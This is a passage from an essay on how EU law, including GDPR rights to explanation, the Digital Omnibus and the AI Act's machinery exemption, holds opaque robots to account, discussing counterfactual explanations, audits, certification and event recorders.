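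Another proposal in the Digital Omnibus package could matter as much for robots. The Commission proposed that information should not count as personal data for an organisation that cannot identify the person by means it is reasonably likely to use. The operator of a patrol robot or a car could then have argued that the GDPR did not cover strangers recorded by its cameras. White, in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*, reports that the Council kept the existing definition, but Rijo (2026), in *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*, describes the result as a relative definition with a new article on pseudonymised data.

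The Commission also wanted to let controllers refuse access requests, or charge for them, when people use the right for purposes other than protecting their data. That might have applied to someone seeking an explanation to prepare a discrimination claim. The May compromise instead requires the controller to demonstrate an abusive intention. Its recital gives the example of someone who provokes a refusal solely to claim compensation. It also includes requests meant to "adversely affect a judicial procedure", and a controller facing a lawsuit might try to rely on that wording.

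Both the Commission's wording and the May compromise keep the word "solely", so neither would help someone whom a guard removes after genuinely reviewing a robot's alert. National governments agreed their negotiating mandate on 21 October 2026, two weeks after a first attempt failed. The Parliament had not adopted a position by 25 October, according to Rijo, and negotiations cannot begin until it does. Its civil liberties and industry committees published a joint draft in June that largely keeps the safeguards on automated decisions from an earlier draft, according to MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026).

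## How opaque robots could be held to account

A better-drafted right to an explanation would not help much if nobody could explain the machine's decisions. Partly for this reason, Wachter and colleagues ended their article with research questions. Researchers have since made more progress on some than on others.

### Simplified models and the price of interpretability

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi noted that people often see interpretability as conflicting with accuracy and efficiency. For robots, they suggested "proxy or simplified models or rule extraction", which might provide legally required explanations without much loss of performance.

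A simplified model is a readable model, such as a short decision tree, that imitates the opaque one. To build it, an engineer feeds many inputs to the opaque model, records the outputs, and fits the simpler model to them. Rule extraction has the same aim but produces if-then rules, such as "if someone stays by a door for more than eight minutes after closing time, raise an alert." The robot keeps using its original model, so it performs as well as before.

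This approach is weak because the explanation describes a different model from the one that made the decision. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, points out that a copy that agrees with the original 90 percent of the time is wrong in a tenth of cases, and people can't tell from the explanation alone whether their case is one of them. A copy can also match the original almost perfectly and still give the wrong reasons. Suppose a model predicts rearrest from age and criminal record, both of which correlate with race in the data. A copy that uses race might make nearly the same predictions, and a defendant would then be told that the model predicted his rearrest because he is black, although the original never used race.

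Rudin also rejects the premise that interpretable models have to be less accurate. COMPAS, a commercial program that American courts use to predict rearrest, needs more than 130 factors. A model with three rules, using only age and the number of past crimes, is about as accurate. When Rudin worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, the competing algorithms differed by at most 1 percent on a fixed dataset. Being able to read the results helped the team more, because it exposed errors in the data. Rudin is especially scathing about a chart of the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability, published by the American defence research agency DARPA, because the chart had no units on its axes and no data behind it.

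This is good evidence against assuming a trade-off, but most of it comes from tables of meaningful facts, such as age or past convictions, whereas a patrol robot starts from camera images. Rudin accepts that deep learning has brought major gains with images and that interpretability is harder to define for them, though some forms can be built in without losing accuracy. Farooq and Iqbal (2025), in *Towards Transparent Ethical AI*, add that robots combine several sensors and often have to decide in real time.

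Farooq and Iqbal suggest hybrid systems, in which a complex model works alongside readable rules. In a patrol robot, an opaque network could detect a person and time her stay, while a published rule determined whether that justified an alert. Errors in detection would still be hard to explain, but anyone could examine the rule. I expect this would work better for loitering than for "suspicious behaviour", which is difficult to reduce to a rule.

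### Counterfactual explanations

Later in 2017, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell's *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* proposed telling a person which facts would have had to be different for the result to change. Such a counterfactual explanation needs neither a readable model nor a simplified copy. In the paper's example, a loan applicant learns that the lender refused her because she earned £30,000, and that it would have accepted her if she had earned £45,000.

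In their general formula, a system returned score *p* because the variables *V* had the values *v*₁, *v*₂ and so on. If those values had been *v*₁′, *v*₂′ and so on, with every other variable unchanged, the score would have been *p*′. Ideally the new values are as close as possible to the old ones. For a decision function *f* and a person's data *x*, the task is therefore to find the *x*′ closest to *x* for which *f*(*x*′) differs from *f*(*x*). This requires running *f* many times but not understanding how it works.

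Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell wanted people to receive such explanations for all automated decisions, favourable or not, even if a human took part or the effects were minor. That is more than EU law guarantees.

Take an invented patrol robot that calculates a score as follows and raises an alert at 0.6:

score = 0.04 × minutes in place + 0.3 if after hours

A woman who waits by a loading bay for ten minutes after hours scores 0.4 + 0.3 = 0.7, so the robot alerts a guard. The operator could tell her that any stay under 7.5 minutes would have raised no alert, without disclosing the weights or the threshold. If she was there for only five minutes, she can dispute the robot's timing. Otherwise, she knows how to avoid an alert next time.

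But another true explanation is that ten minutes during opening hours would have scored only 0.4. Whether that is a smaller change than leaving 2.5 minutes earlier depends on how one compares minutes with the time of day, which the general formula doesn't specify. She can't learn from either explanation why being there after hours counts as much as 7.5 minutes of waiting, or whether people who linger are more dangerous. She also can't tell whether the robot confused her with someone else, or whether it flags some groups more often than others. If she was waiting for a colleague, the score doesn't take that into account.

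Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell foresaw part of the problem. They wrote that the smallest change may not be the most helpful, and suggested offering several counterfactuals. A pilot study in *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations* (2025) supports them. The counterfactuals its 20 participants preferred matched the closest ones in only 63.81 percent of cases.

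Some facts are also beyond a person's control. *From Facts to Foils* (2025) compared counterfactual and causal explanations of automated devices in a study of 17 people. When nobody could have changed the relevant conditions, the two kinds of explanation differed only in wording. If a robot flags someone because of the way she walks, a counterfactual explanation gives her grounds to complain but no useful advice.

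Roboticists have taken up the idea. *Temporal Counterfactual Explanations of Behaviour Tree Decisions* (2025), for example, applies it to behaviour trees, the branching plans that many robots use to choose their next action. This is an easier setting than image recognition because engineers can already read these plans.

### Whether explanations help people who deal with robots

The evidence for explanations is limited. *When Robots Say No* (2025) reports an experiment with 38 people in two groups of 19. The robot did something that significantly reduced trust in both groups, but only one group received an explanation. By the last measurement, trust had almost recovered in the group with the explanation, with an average score of 7.89, while the other group had reached only 6.21.

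The difference is fairly large, though the sample was small and 28 of the participants were men. A bigger limitation for accountability is that the scores measure trust, so an explanation that restored people's trust in an untrustworthy robot would score well.

Winikoff (2026), in *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents*, found less benefit. The paper is about software agents that act on explicit beliefs, desires and intentions, not physical robots. In its example, an agent fetches its own staff card to get coffee from a kitchen. When asked why, it gives six factors, including that a colleague with a coffee machine was out and that it preferred kitchen coffee to shop coffee. It gives only two factors when asked why it took its own card instead of a colleague's, namely that it had a card and that it preferred to use its own.

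Winikoff found some evidence that people preferred the shorter, contrastive answers and trusted the system more after them. But giving an explanation had no clear benefit over giving none, and in some situations a full explanation was worse than none. These findings fit the Court of Justice's view that a controller cannot meet its duty by describing every step in detail. They also suggest that regulators should test explanations on people before prescribing a format.

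### Auditing a system from the outside

For systems that stay opaque, Wachter and colleagues proposed algorithmic auditing and certification before use. An auditor can choose the inputs, compare the outputs and look for patterns without seeing the code. In *Gender Shades* (2018), Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three commercial programs that guessed people's gender from photographs. The error rate reached 34.7 percent for darker-skinned women but never exceeded 0.8 percent for lighter-skinned men. A security robot that recognises people from camera images could have a similar fault, which a passer-by could not discover from an explanation of her own case alone.

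Audits are weaker at finding causes. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a simple model to COMPAS's scores, found that the model depended on race, and accused COMPAS of depending on race too. Rudin replies that the model only approximated COMPAS, which may not use race beyond its correlation with age and criminal history. An unequal result can be a serious problem whatever its cause, but the remedy depends on the cause.

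In *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (2022), Bordt, Finck and colleagues prefer testing decisions directly to relying on explanations generated afterwards. A bank that has refused a customer does not want to help her challenge the refusal, and it can usually choose among several explanations without anyone noticing. The patrol robot's operator could do the same. It might mention the 7.5 minutes and leave out the closing time if the after-hours rule is hardest to defend.

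Bordt and colleagues admit that researchers still need to work out how to examine opaque systems. Robots add a practical difficulty, since an auditor has to put people in front of the machine or persuade the operator to run recorded footage through the robot's software. Bordt and colleagues conclude that a society that will not allow the operator any discretion has to forbid black-box models and require interpretable or otherwise constrained ones.

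Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi left open whether tests of inputs and outputs would satisfy the law. A general audit does not satisfy the right of access, because the Court of Justice requires an explanation of the person's own result. A counterfactual explanation might meet that requirement.

### Certification before use

The AI Act requires providers to assess high-risk systems before selling them. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, confirmed that this requirement applies from 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The legislators blamed the delay on late technical standards and unprepared national authorities.

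One advantage of certification over the GDPR's safeguards is that adding a human guard does not take a robot out of the rules on high-risk systems, whereas it might take a decision out of Article 22. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard's summary of the Commission's draft guidelines, human involvement has no effect on whether a system is high-risk because it does not change the system's purpose.

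The certification rules still have gaps. If a provider has lawfully sold even one unit of a model before the starting date, it can keep selling that model without certification as long as the design stays the same. A patrol robot launched in November 2027 could therefore remain on sale for years, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. Under the regulation, manufacturers also don't have to bring in an outside assessor just because a product contains a high-risk AI safety component, if the relevant product law doesn't require one. And because a certificate covers a type of machine, it doesn't explain why a particular robot flagged a particular person.

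### Event recorders and transparency standards

A recorder is better suited to that question. Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka proposed an "ethical black box" for robots in 2017, and the European Parliament asked for something similar that year. The best-known example of what such records can reveal is a crash in March 2018, when a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board used the car's data to establish that the system had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. The system switched between classifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, but never classified her as a pedestrian. The software made no allowance for people crossing outside a crosswalk.

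Wachter and colleagues had included recognising pedestrians among the tasks at the start of their article. Investigators could identify a design fault from the log without anyone explaining the network's internal calculations. But they were conducting an official investigation with access to the company's data, and a person wrongly flagged in a shopping centre is unlikely to get an investigation like that.

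The EU's Machinery Regulation has a similar limit. It requires certain machines with self-evolving behaviour to record data on safety-related decisions and keep the data for a year, but only so that the manufacturer can prove compliance if a national authority asks. That provision gives an injured worker no right to the data.

IEEE 7001-2021, a voluntary standard for autonomous systems, grades transparency from 0 to 5, separately for groups such as users, bystanders and accident investigators. A buyer could use it to demand a robot that answers questions about what it has just done. A robot could earn a high grade for making information available even if its decisions were unfair.

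### Whether robots and software should share rules

Wachter and colleagues called it "dangerous" to regulate algorithms, AI and robots separately and imprecisely, because concerns about fairness, transparency, interpretability and accountability are "equivalent". This is plausible for those four concerns, but a robot arm can crush a hand even if its software is fair and fully interpretable, and an appeal cannot undo the injury. Speed limits, guards and emergency stops need rules written for machines. Wachter and colleagues left room for such rules, since they wanted requirements to vary with context and safety risks. The main question is whether separate rules on physical hazards can exist without replacing the shared rules on decisions.

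The July amendments test this. Annex I of the AI Act lists EU product laws in two sections. High-risk AI in products under Section A must meet the Act's requirements as well as those of the product law. For products under Section B, only a few of the Act's provisions apply, and the product law sets most of the requirements. Regulation 2026/1744 moved machinery, which includes many robots, from Section A to Section B.

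According to Recital 42, the reason is that applying both laws "might lead to overlaps" and that the "specific nature" of machinery justified a sectoral approach. DIGITALEUROPE's *AI omnibus* (2026), a statement from the technology industry's association, claims that ending the double assessment saves a typical small or medium-sized firm up to €600,000 in the first year. Politics also played a part. Bracy, in *EU agrees to amend AI Act, clarifies overlap with machinery rules*, reports that Germany pushed hard to limit the Act's reach into industry and that Chancellor Friedrich Merz promised to seek an exemption for industrial AI where possible.

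The overlap argument is hard to reconcile with recital 37 of the same regulation, which describes the AI Act as dealing with risks specific to AI, including bias and a lack of transparency, and as complementing the product laws "without duplicating them". The recital also lists ways companies could already combine the two sets of checks.

The Commission must now add requirements for high-risk AI to the Machinery Regulation. These requirements must reflect the AI Act's rules on matters such as data, documentation, record-keeping, transparency and human oversight, and apply by 2 August 2028. The regulation itself applies from 20 January 2027. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), a note from a French organisation concerned with occupational risks, says the aim is to reorganise the obligations rather than abolish them, but the effect will depend on what the Commission writes.

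In *Simpler AI rules must not mean weaker safety for Europe's workers*, published in Social Europe, the European Trade Union Confederation imagines a forklift whose AI braking system fails to recognise a worker and leaves no record of why. It objects that workers could wait until 2028 for protection. In the meantime, manufacturers can rely on standards developed under the AI Act, but standards cannot create duties that are missing from the law.

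Machinery loses no more time than medical devices do, which weakens the complaint about delay. The amendments postponed the AI Act's rules for AI in products from August 2027 to August 2028, even for products that stayed in Section A. The confederation also says that the Machinery Regulation has no equivalent AI-specific obligations. The regulation lacks the full set, but it does require some decisions to be recorded.

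Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi's warning seems most justified when it concerns the content of the rules. The Commission has to add "health and safety requirements", and a robot that stops members of one ethnic group more often than others may be safe in that sense. The Commission could still carry over the AI Act's rules on bias, since it must reflect the relevant requirements and keep a consistent level of protection, but fairness fits less naturally into a law about machine safety.

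The new boundary also puts different robots under different rules. According to Sidley's *The EU AI Act’s Machinery Exemption*, the exemption does not cover medical devices, so a surgical robot can remain under the Act's full requirements while a factory robot with similar software does not. Toys also stay in Section A, so the rules for a companion robot may depend on whether it counts as a toy or a household machine.

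A robot used for a purpose listed in Annex III appears to stay under the AI Act. The exemption covers only systems that are high-risk under Article 6(1) because of the product they belong to, while the listed purposes make a system high-risk under Article 6(2). Patrol and companion robots with a listed use should still have to meet the Act's requirements for that use. Ahmadi and Haas (2026), writing for the law firm Taylor Wessing, therefore advise manufacturers of AI for machines to check each use against Annex III.

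This is an inference from the wording, and it is least certain where the same software does both jobs, as when a patrol robot uses one vision system to avoid bumping into people and to identify them. For products in Section A, the regulation specifies which assessment applies if a system also has a listed purpose. It has no such rule for machinery, so a court may have to decide how to treat the robot.
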